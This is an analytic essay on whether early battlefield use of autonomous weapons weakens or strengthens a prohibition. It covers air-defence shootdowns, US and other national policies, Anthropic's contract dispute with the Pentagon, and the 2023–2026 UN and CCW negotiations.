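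Suppose a navy lets a computer fire a gun at incoming missiles because its sailors react too slowly. Officers train with the procedure, other navies buy the same gun, and engineers design the next one assuming that no person will approve individual shots. Twenty years later, a diplomat who proposes that a person approve every target seems to be attacking normal practice, although no government ever announced that so little human control was enough.

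Bode and Huelss saw something similar in American drone strikes. Few states carried out such strikes, and there was little agreement about their legality, so they didn't create customary law, but they still made later strikes harder to challenge. Bode and Huelss cite a 2013 poll in which 75% of American voters approved of drone strikes on people and other targets considered a threat to the United States. The poll doesn't show that years of strikes produced this approval, since voters may have favoured them from the start.

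### Air defence and the shrinking role of the operator

Air defence is the main example in this research. Bode and Watts (2021), in *Meaning-less Human Control*, examined 28 air defence systems, a type of weapon that at least 89 armed forces use. Designers automated these systems gradually, often through software updates, and operators went from controlling the weapon to supervising it. In many engagements they now only approve or veto what the computer proposes. Several short-range systems can detect a target and fire at it within about six seconds, which leaves operators almost no time to check anything.

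Bode and Watts studied what operators did when air defense systems shot down the wrong aircraft. In July 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* destroyed Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis combat system correctly showed that the airliner was climbing, but the crew told the captain that it was descending. Aegis had also changed the airliner's track number without the captain's knowledge, and the old number now belonged to an American jet landing on a carrier. The captain gave the order to fire four minutes after the airliner appeared on radar. The captain of a nearby frigate, the *Sides*, had the same radar data but no Aegis, and decided that the aircraft was not behaving like an attacker.

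The Patriot missile batteries that shot down a British and an American jet in 2003 show the effect of automation more clearly. The crew that destroyed the British Tornado had about a minute to decide, and the 22-year-old officer who made the decision had just finished training. The US Army trusted the automatic mode so much that it had lowered its experience and training requirements for crews. It also knew that the software sometimes misclassified aircraft, but it kept promising a technical fix instead of warning the operators. Two of the 11 targets that Patriots engaged in that campaign were friendly aircraft.

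The other two cases involved Russian-made missiles. In 2014 a Buk launcher destroyed Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 over eastern Ukraine, killing 298 people, apparently while operating without the command vehicle and radar that normally support it. In January 2020 an Iranian Tor-M1 crew shot down a Ukrainian airliner with 176 people on board. The crew had about ten seconds to interpret the radar data and could not reach their superiors.

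Officials usually blame such disasters on human error, as Iran did in 2020. Bode and Watts think this protects the technology from scrutiny, and that designers have left operators with a job nobody could do reliably. Operators have little to do while the computer works well, but must notice its mistakes within seconds.

Bode and Watts conclude that human control over some attacks has become "meaningless" in two senses. Operators can't properly consider the decision, and the amount of control that armed forces treat as adequate has shrunk over the years. They argue that control is meaningful only if operators understand how the system selects targets and where it tends to fail, know what is happening around them, and can question the computer's proposal. They warn that armed forces have quietly accepted much less than this while diplomats debate how much control to require.

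The Patriot case supports this conclusion better than the others. On the *Vincennes*, the crew misread a correct display. Nobody has established how much automation the Buk crew used. Bode and Watts think the Tor was probably in manual mode, and a frightened crew cut off from its commanders would be dangerous with any missile. The study also covers only disasters, so it can't show how often operators correctly overrule the computer, or how many ships automation has saved.

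Some situations may also justify very little human control. A writer in War on the Rocks argues that keeping a person in the loop sometimes works less well than leaving one out, and gives the example of ships defending themselves against very fast attacks. If a sailor stops to deliberate about a missile six seconds away, the ship may be lost. It is harder to say whether governments will apply a standard developed for missiles over open sea to drones that target people on land.

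### How national policies accommodate practice

Laws and policies on human control often allow what armed forces already do. Since 1987, US law has required an "affirmative human decision" before a missile defence system uses lethal force, but it has never defined the term. John Hawley, an Army psychologist with long experience of the Patriot, said that little more than "a warm body" at the control station would satisfy the requirement.

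The main American policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon first issued in 2012. The version that took effect in January 2023, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), covers both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. Its central requirement is that designers let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a person to approve each target.

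People disagreed from the start about how restrictive the directive was. Human Rights Watch called the 2012 version the world's first moratorium on fully autonomous weapons. The physicist Mark Gubrud replied that its ten-year expiry date was routine and that officials could waive its restrictions. The directive also treated a weapon as semi-autonomous if an operator had selected "specific target groups", which critics thought could cover weapons that were effectively autonomous. The 2023 revision added a flowchart and a working group but, as Breaking Defense reported, no major new limits.

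In June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum on military AI that ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that the memorandum also requires annual reviews to keep the policy up to date with the technology. According to Small Wars Journal, the reviews should ensure that autonomous weapons respect the chain of command. Respect for the chain of command is a procedural norm in Bode and Huelss's sense, and a weapon could comply with it without any person choosing its targets.

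The update was still pending when Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* discussed it in July. It was due in early September, but the 2023 text appears to be the latest public version.

The Pentagon is reorganising its forces around these weapons. On 30 September, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans for a twelfth combatant command, one of the military's top-level headquarters (Peniston 2026, *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*). An internal memo has since set near-term deadlines for establishing it, according to Vincent (2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). The new command could matter more than the wording of the directive. Legro found that the beliefs of armed services predicted which limits survived the Second World War, and the command would contain many officers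 whose careers depended on autonomous weapons.

Militaries do not always follow even permissive rules. In October a congressional watchdog reported that Pentagon AI projects, including some weapons, do not always closely follow the department's guidelines (Eisner (2026), in *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*).

China has taken a stricter position in public. In 2016 it supported a binding protocol on the use of autonomous weapons and compared it to the ban on blinding lasers, which governments had agreed to before any army used such lasers in war. Bode and Huelss point out that China did not define the weapons it had in mind. Its 2018 definition covered only lethal, indiscriminate weapons that could learn by themselves and that nobody could stop once they had started, a description that fits hardly any existing weapon.

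Britain's definition was also narrow. In 2017 its defence ministry reserved the word "autonomous" for systems that could understand "higher-level intent and direction", which excluded the weapons that armies were likely to have soon. The American directive permits autonomous weapons under a flexible standard, and the Chinese and British definitions applied mainly to weapons that did not exist, so armed forces in all three countries could carry on much as before.

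### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

Companies can resist a military practice by refusing to supply the technology for it. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, relaxed its terms for national security customers but still prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes what followed, based on a later court opinion. In January 2026 Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts, and in February he gave Anthropic three days to accept. The company refused. In March he declared the use of Claude in the Pentagon's systems a significant supply-chain risk, and the department ordered it removed within 180 days.

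On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk, with one judge dissenting (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*).

The government argued that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk, because an army can't safely depend on software that its maker might restrict or alter. The majority accepted this argument.

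On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argues that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive. It also says that the ruling conflicts with a California federal court's decision on a parallel designation, and that Hegseth skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress required (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)). The court had not ruled on the petition by 20 November. Morse thought the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026)).

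None of these rulings decides whether autonomous weapons are acceptable, but the dispute may still affect the norm. Condemnation normally penalizes a government for using a weapon. Here the government penalized a company for objecting to a use, which could discourage other companies from objecting. The June memorandum goes further by barring a company from withdrawing a model from military use on its own, even over safety concerns, as The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting ‘most advanced AI’ into military hands* explains.

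Suppliers have limited influence. An army can switch to a competitor or write its own software, and makers of general-purpose parts may not know who uses them. Russia, for example, evidently put Nvidia computers in its drones without needing the company's approval.

### What would count against the theory

The idea that norms grow out of practice can become circular. If researchers infer a norm from how crews operate Patriot batteries, they can't then use that norm to explain why crews operate them that way. The speed of modern missiles may be enough to explain the practice, since it gives every navy the same reason to automate.

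Evidence from outside the practice would better test the theory that routine use sets a standard. The theory would gain support if governments cited air defence to justify autonomous attacks on people, or if crews left decisions to the computer even when they had ample time to check. It would lose support if governments accepted automatic fire against missiles for decades but still refused it against people. Past practice could even support a restrictive norm, since the ICRC presented its proposed limits as consistent with how armies already used these weapons.

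Another test is whether armed forces restore human control after a failure. After the 2003 shootdowns, American commanders required Patriot crews to get permission from the Air Force before firing. Hawley said this took the Patriot "out of the fight", because crews had too little time to ask when a ballistic missile was approaching. The rule did restore human control, but training became only slightly longer, and the Army had an unusually strong reason to act because the victims were allied airmen. After the *Vincennes* disaster, a seven-year research project led the Navy to redesign the Aegis displays, but it kept the automation.

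Preparing to use a weapon is not enough to make it acceptable. The nuclear taboo kept growing in the 1950s even though every American armed service was planning to use nuclear weapons. Submarine warfare fits the theory better. In an article for general readers, Bode and Huelss (2017) cite the unrestricted submarine attacks of the Second World War as an example of practice undermining an agreed norm.

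Governments can reverse even a long-established practice, as they did with landmines, but the recent exits from the mine treaty show that such a reversal may not last.

Giving up autonomous targeting would be harder to verify than giving up mines. Inspectors can count mines and watch engineers blow them up, whereas an army could remove an automatic mode with one software update and restore it with another. But armies might accept the change more easily, because they could keep the weapon and change only how they used it, as American commanders did with the Patriot.

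## How governments have responded at the United Nations since the first reported uses

Diplomats began discussing autonomous weapons at the United Nations in 2014, before the reported attacks in Libya and Ukraine. How governments have responded since those attacks is a rough test of whether early use weakens or strengthens support for a prohibition. We would expect governments to lose interest in a prohibition as the weapons spread if early use dooms it, but if early use creates stigma, we would expect more governments to want a prohibition and some to condemn particular attacks. So far, more governments have become willing to negotiate, but the United States and Russia have resisted a treaty. No government appears to have condemned an attack on the grounds that a machine chose the target.

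### How the CCW works

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons contains few rules of its own. Its parties add protocols, each of which covers one kind of weapon and binds only the states that accept it. The five existing protocols include limits on mines and the ban on blinding lasers. The parties decide by consensus, so any one of the 128 can block a proposal. This makes agreement slow but helps explain why the United States, Russia, China and India take part.

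Since 2017 most of the work on autonomous weapons has taken place in a group of governmental experts, which any party can join. In 2023 the parties gave the group the task of formulating "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", as quoted in Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). The word "instrument" is deliberately vague and can mean either a treaty or a declaration with no legal force.

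Most supporters of a treaty want to prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest, as the Red Cross proposals described earlier would do. Edwards (2026), in *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*, reports that the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, wants similar prohibitions. Under such a treaty, an army could probably still send a Harpy against a remote radar station, within limits on time and area, but it could not release drones to attack every soldier they found.

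### Votes in the General Assembly

All 193 UN members can vote in the General Assembly, where resolutions need only a majority and are not binding. The Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, votes each autumn, and the full Assembly votes again some weeks later.

The UN General Assembly's First Committee approved its first resolution on autonomous weapons in 2023 by 164 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions (Convention on Cluster Munitions, *First Committee Report 2023*). The vote was 161 to 3, with 13 abstentions, in 2024 (Stop Killer Robots, *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly*) and 156 to 5, with 8 abstentions, in 2025 (Stop Killer Robots, *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*). The number in favour rose to 163 on 29 October 2026 (Stop Killer Robots, *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*).

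The dip in votes in favour in 2025 came mainly from lower attendance. In both 2023 and 2024, 177 states voted or abstained, but only 169 did in 2025. The share in favour stayed nearly level, at about 93% in 2023, 91% in 2024 and 92% in 2025.

Mixing committee votes with votes in the full Assembly can create a false trend. Podar (2024), in *166 States Vote to Adopt Lethal Autonomous Weapons Resolution at the UNGA*, reports that support in the full Assembly rose from 152 in 2023 to 166 in 2024. Support in the committee fell by three over the same period. The total grew between the committee and Assembly votes in 2024 because five more countries, including Botswana and Grenada, voted in favour.

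Support held up, with similar vote totals, even as the resolutions called for more. The 2023 resolution requested that the Secretary-General collect states' views. The 2024 resolution set up talks in New York open to all UN members, and the 2025 resolution called on the CCW to finish its text with a view to future negotiations.

### Which governments changed sides

The five governments that voted against the 2023 resolution were Belarus, India, Mali, Niger and Russia. A year later only Belarus and Russia did so again, joined by North Korea, which had abstained in 2023. The most important change came in 2025, when the United States voted against, along with Russia and Israel. The United States had voted in favour in 2023, as *Large majority against killer robots* (2023) records.

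The United States changed its vote more than its policy on a treaty. In March 2023, under President Biden, the State Department told Breaking Defense (2023) that it was "not the right time to begin negotiating a legally binding instrument". The United States could vote for that year's resolution because it only called for a report.

By the time of the 2025 vote, the resolution had become stronger and Donald Trump had returned to office. The United States also opposed a related resolution on military AI that year, after supporting a similar one in 2024. It objected that the resolution could lead to global governance of the technology, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. This objection to international regulation in general would apply whether or not anyone had used an autonomous weapon.

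### The text of September 2026

On 4 September 2026 the expert group adopted a set of elements by consensus, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years. Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) called this a first step towards talks on a possible treaty. The group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, presented the elements to a preparatory meeting the following week, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a software-generated transcript whose exact wording is not always reliable.

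The elements begin by describing what a lethal autonomous weapon system is, which the group had failed to agree on for years. Drafts from 2024 onwards described it as a combination of weapons and other technology that can identify or select a target, and attack it, without human intervention in those tasks. The United States praised the final description as flexible and clear, and Italy thought it broad enough to refine in later negotiations. A weapon that fits the description is not automatically forbidden.

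The other main provisions affirm that the law of war applies to these weapons and require control and human judgement to ensure that attacks comply with it. They also call for measures to reduce risk at each stage of a weapon's life, on the basis that people can understand its use and expected effects. The last part deals with responsibility and accountability.

Italy noted that people may exercise this control directly or indirectly. Indirect control is compatible with the looser kind of rule, under which no one approves individual targets. The text therefore establishes that human control is necessary but does not specify how much a person must have.

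Supporters of a treaty accepted the report with regret. Brazil complained that it omitted earlier drafts' references to reliability, predictability and traceability, and that it failed to recognise an existing ban on weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate or limit. Austria said a few delegations had demanded fundamental changes at the last minute. Governments also disagreed about what they had adopted. France said the report contained clear prohibitions, while Cuba complained that others had removed them.

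Still, this was the first time that Russia, the United States and the treaty's supporters had agreed on a text this detailed. In September 2025 Brazil spoke for 42 countries that were ready to negotiate on the basis of the group's draft, and a year later more than 70 were ready. Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted 66 CCW parties among them, just over half of all parties.

### What governments wanted next

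The expert group left the next step to the CCW's Review Conference in November. The table lists the positions governments took in the weeks before the conference.

| Government | Next step it wanted | Reason it gave |
|---|---|---|
| Austria, Brazil, New Zealand | Negotiate a binding protocol | More discussion would not settle the remaining disputes, and the need is urgent |
| France | Preferably negotiate, but accept a mandate that everyone could support | The group had agreed a solid basis, but views differed |
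| Singapore | Stay open to more legal and technical work | A treaty without the main military powers would not be effective |
| China | Agree a mandate acceptable to all | Rules for new technology should develop within the CCW |
| India | Continue structured discussion | Rules should not impede legitimate research or stigmatise new technology |
| Russia | Continue discussion, with no new restrictions | Existing law is enough, and the weapons can reduce harm |
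| United States | Work for five more years on a non-binding instrument | Existing law applies, and non-binding rules are easier to update |

Britain welcomed the September text and wanted a new mandate, but did not say whether that mandate should lead to a treaty. It also did not join a call by 50 states, led by Ireland, for the expert group to draft a protocol in 25 days of meetings during 2027. Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026) describes that plan, citing The Guardian.

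Campaigners' counts of support vary because they measure different commitments. Stop Killer Robots says that 130 countries, including some outside the CCW, favour a binding instrument. During the Review Conference it also published *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, but Jurist describes those 98 as "supporting or open to negotiating" one. Fewer states supported more specific proposals. Just over 70 were ready to negotiate from the group's draft, and 50 backed the Irish timetable.

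### The Review Conference

The conference opened in Geneva on 16 November and stalled immediately because Russia blocked the agenda in a dispute over the rights of observers, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). Russia had already complained in September that non-governmental observers were making "accusatory, politicized statements", as the United Nations transcript of the preparatory meeting's first session records.

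*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the most detailed account of what followed. Early in the week, a clear majority backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening, all its main provisions were in square brackets, which mark disputed wording. On Friday the treaty's supporters began to make concessions. The proposed "protocol" became an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements", and by about two in the morning on Saturday the draft's only request was that states "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions".

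Russia reportedly still objected to the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and "prohibitions and restrictions" had been removed. The expert group now has 2027 and 2028 to elaborate an instrument by consensus, and the parties will decide afterwards whether it should be binding.

Switzerland, which chaired the conference, called the mandate a significant step forward. The Red Cross regretted the lack of "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate" for a binding instrument. Both reactions are reasonable. The group's previous mandate was to produce only elements of an instrument. Its new mandate is to produce the instrument itself, but a single government can still prevent the group from finishing it or the parties from making it binding.

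### Who weakened the mandate

News reports differed over which countries were responsible for the weaker agreement. Arab News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributed it to Russia. A Swiss report reproduced in Ziegler's *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026) named the United States "among others" as opposing a specific mandate. CNA's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) blamed the United States, Russia and Israel, but CNA dropped Israel from its summary about three hours later.

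Official statements help reconcile these accounts. Russia told the September meeting that it saw no convincing case for new restrictions and that the expert group should remain a forum for discussion. Its reported objection to the word "negotiate" closely fits that position. The United States was willing to develop an instrument but argued in a working paper dated 4 November that a new binding treaty was unnecessary.

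Both governments therefore opposed a mandate for a binding treaty, and Russia also seems to have resisted negotiating any new limits. Russia's role on the last night is less certain, because the meeting was closed and Løvold, who favours binding rules, relied partly on what delegates said in the corridors. Russia's refusal may have spared the United States from objecting itself. The Americans did not get everything they wanted, since the mandate lasts two years instead of five and leaves a binding protocol possible, but they can still veto such a protocol in 2028.

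### Has any government condemned an autonomous attack?

Governments have condemned Russian attacks on Ukrainian civilians many times, but apparently never because software had selected the target. At the preparatory meeting, a few weeks after the Zaporizhzhia findings appeared, Austria, Brazil and Mexico called for negotiations. They spoke of urgency or the speed of technological change and did not name a particular attack.

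This is partly because autonomy is hard to prove, and an uncertain claim about software would give Russia something to dispute. Ukraine, the government with most reason to complain, is also testing similar drones. Supporters of a treaty have reason to avoid accusations in the CCW because they need Russia's consent. Campaigners are freer to name attacks, which may be one reason Russia wanted to restrict what observers could say.

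International officials have not treated the reported attacks as breaking a taboo either. In August the UN and the Red Cross renewed their call for binding rules, and The Irish Times' *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons* (2026) quotes the warning that "we are now dangerously close to crossing a moral red line". This wording implies that the attacks in Libya and Ukraine did not cross the line. It lets officials keep the prohibition intact for the future, but they pass up the chance to stigmatise anyone for past attacks.

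### How governments use the battlefield as an argument

Supporters of a treaty say battlefield use makes one more urgent. *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026) attributes a call for a treaty to the growing use of autonomous weapons, especially drones, in Ukraine, Lebanon, Iran and elsewhere. UN Secretary-General António Guterres told the November conference that "the nature of warfare is changing". But people still choose the targets for most of the drones in these wars. Guterres was also calling for a ban in 2018, before any of the reported attacks.

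The United States cites military practice to argue against new prohibitions. In its November paper, it stated that "State practice in using autonomy in weapon systems" shows that appropriate use can help armies obey the law and reduce the risk to civilians. It also argued that non-binding rules could keep up with changes in technology and military practice.

This is some of the best evidence so far for Bode and Huelss's theory that routine use sets a standard, because a government is openly citing what armed forces do as a reason not to restrict them. It supports only part of the theory, since the American argument concerns autonomy in general and does not use air defence to justify attacks on people. It also does not show that practice caused the policy, because the United States already opposed a treaty and may have found a convenient argument.

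India's position is the most revealing about stigma. It asked other governments to avoid stigmatising emerging technology, which it would have had little reason to do if it thought moral disapproval was harmless.

### Why votes are weak evidence of cause

The vote totals can't show whether early use changed governments' minds. The UN experts published their report on Libya in 2021, two years before the first resolution, so there is no vote from before the report to compare with later ones. Campaigners had also been lobbying governments since 2013. The number of states ready to negotiate grew from 42 to more than 70, which coincided with new reports from Ukraine but also with the last year of the expert group's mandate, when governments had to decide what to do next.

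A yes vote can also mean different things. The United States voted for the 2023 resolution while opposing a treaty, and other governments may support a treaty in New York because they know someone else will block it in Geneva. SIPRI (2025), a peace research institute in Stockholm, found that governments weigh many considerations that rarely come up in the multilateral debate, which can misleadingly look like a simple choice for or against a binding instrument.

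A government that changed its position soon after a particular attack and gave the attack as its reason would be better evidence. Support in the committee vote of October 2026, about two months after the Zaporizhzhia findings, was seven votes higher than the year before but one vote lower than in 2023. A rise of seven could reflect attendance, which had changed by eight between 2024 and 2025.

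## What would let an early use strengthen a prohibition

An early use can strengthen a prohibition on autonomous weapons only if a prohibition is still possible, and there is a serious argument that it isn't. In *The Perilous Coming Age of AI Warfare* (2024), the defence analyst Paul Scharre calls attempts to ban the weapons entirely "likely futile" because their military value is too great. Armies fight small drones largely by jamming the radio link or attacking the pilot, and a drone that finds its own targets depends on neither. Scharre counts at least 30 countries that already have defences with an automatic mode. *Banning Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, in Issues in Science and Technology, reports that more than a dozen countries are developing advanced autonomous weapons.

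Outsiders can't reliably tell which drones choose their own targets, so a state that gave them up could not check that its enemy had done the same. An army that uses one breaks no commitment, because no treaty forbids these weapons. Each successful attack gives other armies a reason to buy such drones and train with them. Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, warn that it could be difficult to reverse course once armed forces depend on the technology.

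### Weapons that armies used before anyone banned them

The history of weapons taboos answers part of this argument, because armies used gas, nuclear weapons, mines and cluster munitions before most people thought them disgraceful. Scharre and Lamberth note that governments did not fully grasp the horror of gas or nuclear weapons until someone had used them. In *How (not) to stop the killer robots*, Rosert and Sauer (2020) recount that critics called mines barbarous and cowardly in the nineteenth century, that armies then came to regard them as indispensable, and that campaigners discredited them again in the 1990s.

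But these four weapons are a misleading sample, because they leave out weapons that armies kept using despite condemnation. In 1139 a church council banned the use of crossbows against Christians, but they were widespread by the end of the century. Watts (2015), in *Regulation-Tolerant Weapons, Regulation-Resistant Weapons and the Law of War*, gives the more recent example of incendiary weapons. Campaigners could point to burned children in Vietnam, yet governments agreed only to limit the weapons' use near civilians. Armies may still use them against enemy soldiers, largely because few other weapons reach troops in bunkers and trenches so well.

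If we listed more of the weapons that someone once called barbarous, early use would look much more like a step towards acceptance. The four famous cases prove that a ban can follow early use, but we can't infer from them how likely one is.

### The ban on blinding lasers

Governments also banned blinding lasers before any army used them in battle. From the 1960s onwards, around thirty countries took an interest in military lasers, mostly to measure distances, mark targets or disable the optical sensors on tanks. Beams that destroy sensors can also destroy people's eyes. Diplomats first discussed blinding lasers in the 1970s as one of several future weapons, and the subject seemed less urgent than napalm.

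Sweden and Switzerland revived the idea of a ban on blinding lasers in 1986. The Red Cross then held four expert meetings between 1989 and 1991 on what these lasers do to the eye and how people cope with sudden blindness. It tried to persuade governments with this evidence instead of shaming them in public. Although the United States reportedly had at least ten laser weapons in development, it went from opposing a ban to leading support for one. France and Germany wanted to prohibit blinding as a method of war, while the United States and Britain wanted to prohibit only weapons designed to blind. CCW parties adopted the narrower version as a protocol in October 1995.

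Human Rights Watch's *Precedent for Preemption* presented the protocol banning blinding lasers to CCW delegates as a model for banning autonomous weapons. In *Why the Prohibition on Permanently Blinding Lasers is Poor Precedent* (2015), the law professor Rebecca Crootof agreed that the protocol had worked, since no party had violated it and no state had used such lasers in war. But she argued that it had worked for reasons that don't apply to autonomous weapons.

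Armies gave up very little by accepting the laser ban. They kept lasers that dazzle temporarily, which often achieve the same purpose, and other lasers that might blind someone by accident. They also knew exactly what they were giving up. Autonomous weapons, by contrast, can react faster than any person and work where no person could survive, and there is no agreement on which of them a ban would cover. Crootof combined two lists of conditions for a successful ban, one of them from Watts, into a list of twelve, and only one condition, an active public campaign, clearly favoured a ban on autonomous weapons.

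This comparison has held up well, and if the reports from Ukraine are accurate, it is too late to ban autonomous targeting before its first use, as the laser ban did with blinding lasers. But a ban can succeed without meeting every favourable condition. Mines would have failed several of Crootof's conditions in 1990, when armies all over the world relied on them. Watts accepts that patient campaigning can make even an effective, widely deployed weapon easier to regulate.

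### What makes a ban more likely to succeed

Scharre and Lamberth separate whether governments want a ban from whether it can work. Governments weigh a weapon's military value against its horror. A ban is more likely to work if it draws a clear line, armies can obey it in practice, states can check each other's compliance, and only a few states need to cooperate. Watts considers a weapon's effectiveness the most important factor, and adds that governments more readily ban weapons whose wounds field hospitals can't treat.

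Rosert and Sauer looked at the messages and images available to campaigners. "Blinding is cruel" and "mines maim civilians" are simple messages about recognisable injuries. Autonomous weapons have no characteristic injury, and when Rosert and Sauer wrote, there were no well-known photographs of victims.

It is also unclear which weapons count as autonomous. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2019) described fully autonomous weapons as not yet deployed, but a year later Rosert and Sauer wrote that the Harpy already qualified. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) notes that common definitions also cover missiles that home in on radar, some anti-tank weapons and the automatic guns on warships.

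The number of producers can matter even for a very effective weapon. Tens of thousands of Japanese soldiers carried guns in the invasion of Korea in 1592. After 1603 a new government moved Japan's gunsmiths to one city, became almost their only customer, and paid them whether or not they made guns. Guns then played little part in Japanese warfare for about 250 years. No government has comparable control over the cameras, motors and computer chips that go into drones.

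The table rates autonomous weapons and earlier weapons on five of these conditions. The ratings are rough judgements, and anyone who knows how the earlier cases ended will be tempted to rate them to fit the outcome.

| Weapon | Visible horror | Military value | Clear line | Evidence of a breach | Producers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poison gas | High: choking and blistered victims | Low to moderate: masks and wind limit it | Clear: no gas | Good: traces in soil and blood | Many: needs only a chemical industry |
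| Nuclear weapons | Extreme: a single bomb can destroy a city | High, though disputed | Very clear: one kind of explosive | Unmistakable | Few: nine states have them |
| Anti-personnel mines | High: lost limbs | Moderate: they slow an attack | Fairly clear: mines that a person sets off | Good, but armies may dispute who laid them | Many: simple to make |
| Cluster munitions | High, once investigators documented it | Moderate: they cover a wide area | Fairly clear, with exceptions in the definition | Good: unexploded submunitions | Fewer than for mines |
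| Blinding lasers | High: people can easily imagine blindness | Low: dazzlers do a similar job | Clear but narrow: designed to blind | Fair: a distinctive injury, but intent is harder to prove | Few had one close to use |
| Incendiary weapons | High: severe burns | High: they reach dug-in troops | Blurred: depends on how close civilians are | Good: distinctive burns | Many: simple to make |
| Submarines used against merchant ships | High: drowned passengers | High: they can cut off a country's trade | Clear until merchant ships carried guns | Good for the sinking, poor for whether there was a warning | Few: mainly naval powers |
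| Autonomous weapons aimed at people | Potentially high, but no distinctive injury | Moderate to high: they resist jamming | Fairly clear: software that selects people | Poor: the attacker holds the records | Many: cheap civilian parts |
| Autonomous weapons aimed at vehicles | Lower: resembles any strike on a truck | High: vehicles are valuable and easier to recognise | Blurred: includes older homing weapons | Poor, for the same reason | Many: cheap civilian parts |
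| Autonomous weapons aimed at missiles | Very low: no intended victims | Very high: people react too slowly | Fairly clear: the target is a missile | Good: navies describe them openly | Many countries have them |

A ban on automatic missile defences has almost no chance of succeeding, and few people want one. Autonomous weapons that target vehicles are nearly as hard to prohibit. Those that target people are a better candidate for a ban because they are more disturbing and easier to define, but their use is harder to prove than that of gas, nuclear weapons, mines or cluster munitions, which all leave traces that an outsider can recognise. Governments can't do much about how useful drones are or who can make them, but they could make autonomous attacks easier to prove.

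### A ban limited to weapons that target people

Article 36, a British disarmament group, argued in its briefing *Targeting people* (2019) for prohibiting autonomous weapons that target people. Scharre, who thinks a general ban is hopeless, also supports this narrower one. Software would struggle to tell a fighter from a farmer carrying a rifle to protect his land, and Scharre thinks the possible harm far exceeds the military value. Before the final Geneva meetings of 2026, Stop Killer Robots complained in *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) that governments had not addressed such weapons at all.

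The ban would centre on a simple rule, which matters because Scharre and Lamberth find that total bans usually last longer than rules allowing a weapon in some circumstances. The mine and cluster munition treaties combine a total ban with exceptions in the definitions. Scharre and Lamberth also think rules for new technology work better when they refer to a weapon's purpose, as the laser ban does, rather than to technical details. A ban on weapons designed or programmed to select people would follow both pieces of advice.

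But a ban on autonomously targeting people would miss many attacks that kill them. The drone that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia was apparently looking for an object, perhaps a propane tank, so that attack would not have broken the ban. A drone that hunts trucks and kills everyone inside them would not break it either. The best reply is that the Mine Ban Treaty leaves out anti-vehicle mines, which also kill people, and still made anti-personnel mines shameful. A treaty could allow attacks on vehicles but limit their area and duration.

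Scharre's judgement about military value is more doubtful. Both armies in Ukraine use piloted drones to attack individual soldiers, and jamming gives them the same reason to automate those attacks as any other drone attacks.

Supporters of a prohibition also need an argument that will last. Rosert and Sauer, in *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons*, warn that if campaigners object only because the weapons can't distinguish civilians from soldiers, the objection disappears once the weapons can. A writer for Just Security made a similar point about the laser ban, noting that advances in treating blindness could undermine the claim that victims never recover. Rosert and Sauer prefer to argue that letting a machine decide to kill violates human dignity, however accurate the machine is. But the surveys described earlier suggest that Americans care more about errors than about dignity.

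### Records of human decisions

Rosert and Sauer propose that a treaty require human control instead of banning a category of weapon. That requirement would be easier to enforce if armies had to record how they met it. Scharre suggests that whoever authorises an attack should have enough specific information about the target, the weapon, the surroundings and the context to judge whether it is lawful. A useful record would therefore include what that person saw and how long they had to consider it. If it showed only that someone approved the attack, the 20-second approvals reported from Gaza would look the same as careful decisions.

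Inspecting the weapons would be less useful, because armies can easily change the software. Scharre and Lamberth suggest that states worried about swarms of small drones could ban all armed small drones, whatever their software, because outsiders can see a drone but not its program. Such a ban would be much easier to verify, but since they wrote, both armies in Ukraine have come to depend on those drones.

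Armies would keep the records themselves and could change them after a scandal. To guard against this, a treaty could require each unit to send an outside body a digital fingerprint of its record soon after an attack. The fingerprint is a short code calculated from the record. It doesn't disclose the contents, but it will no longer match if anyone alters the record later.

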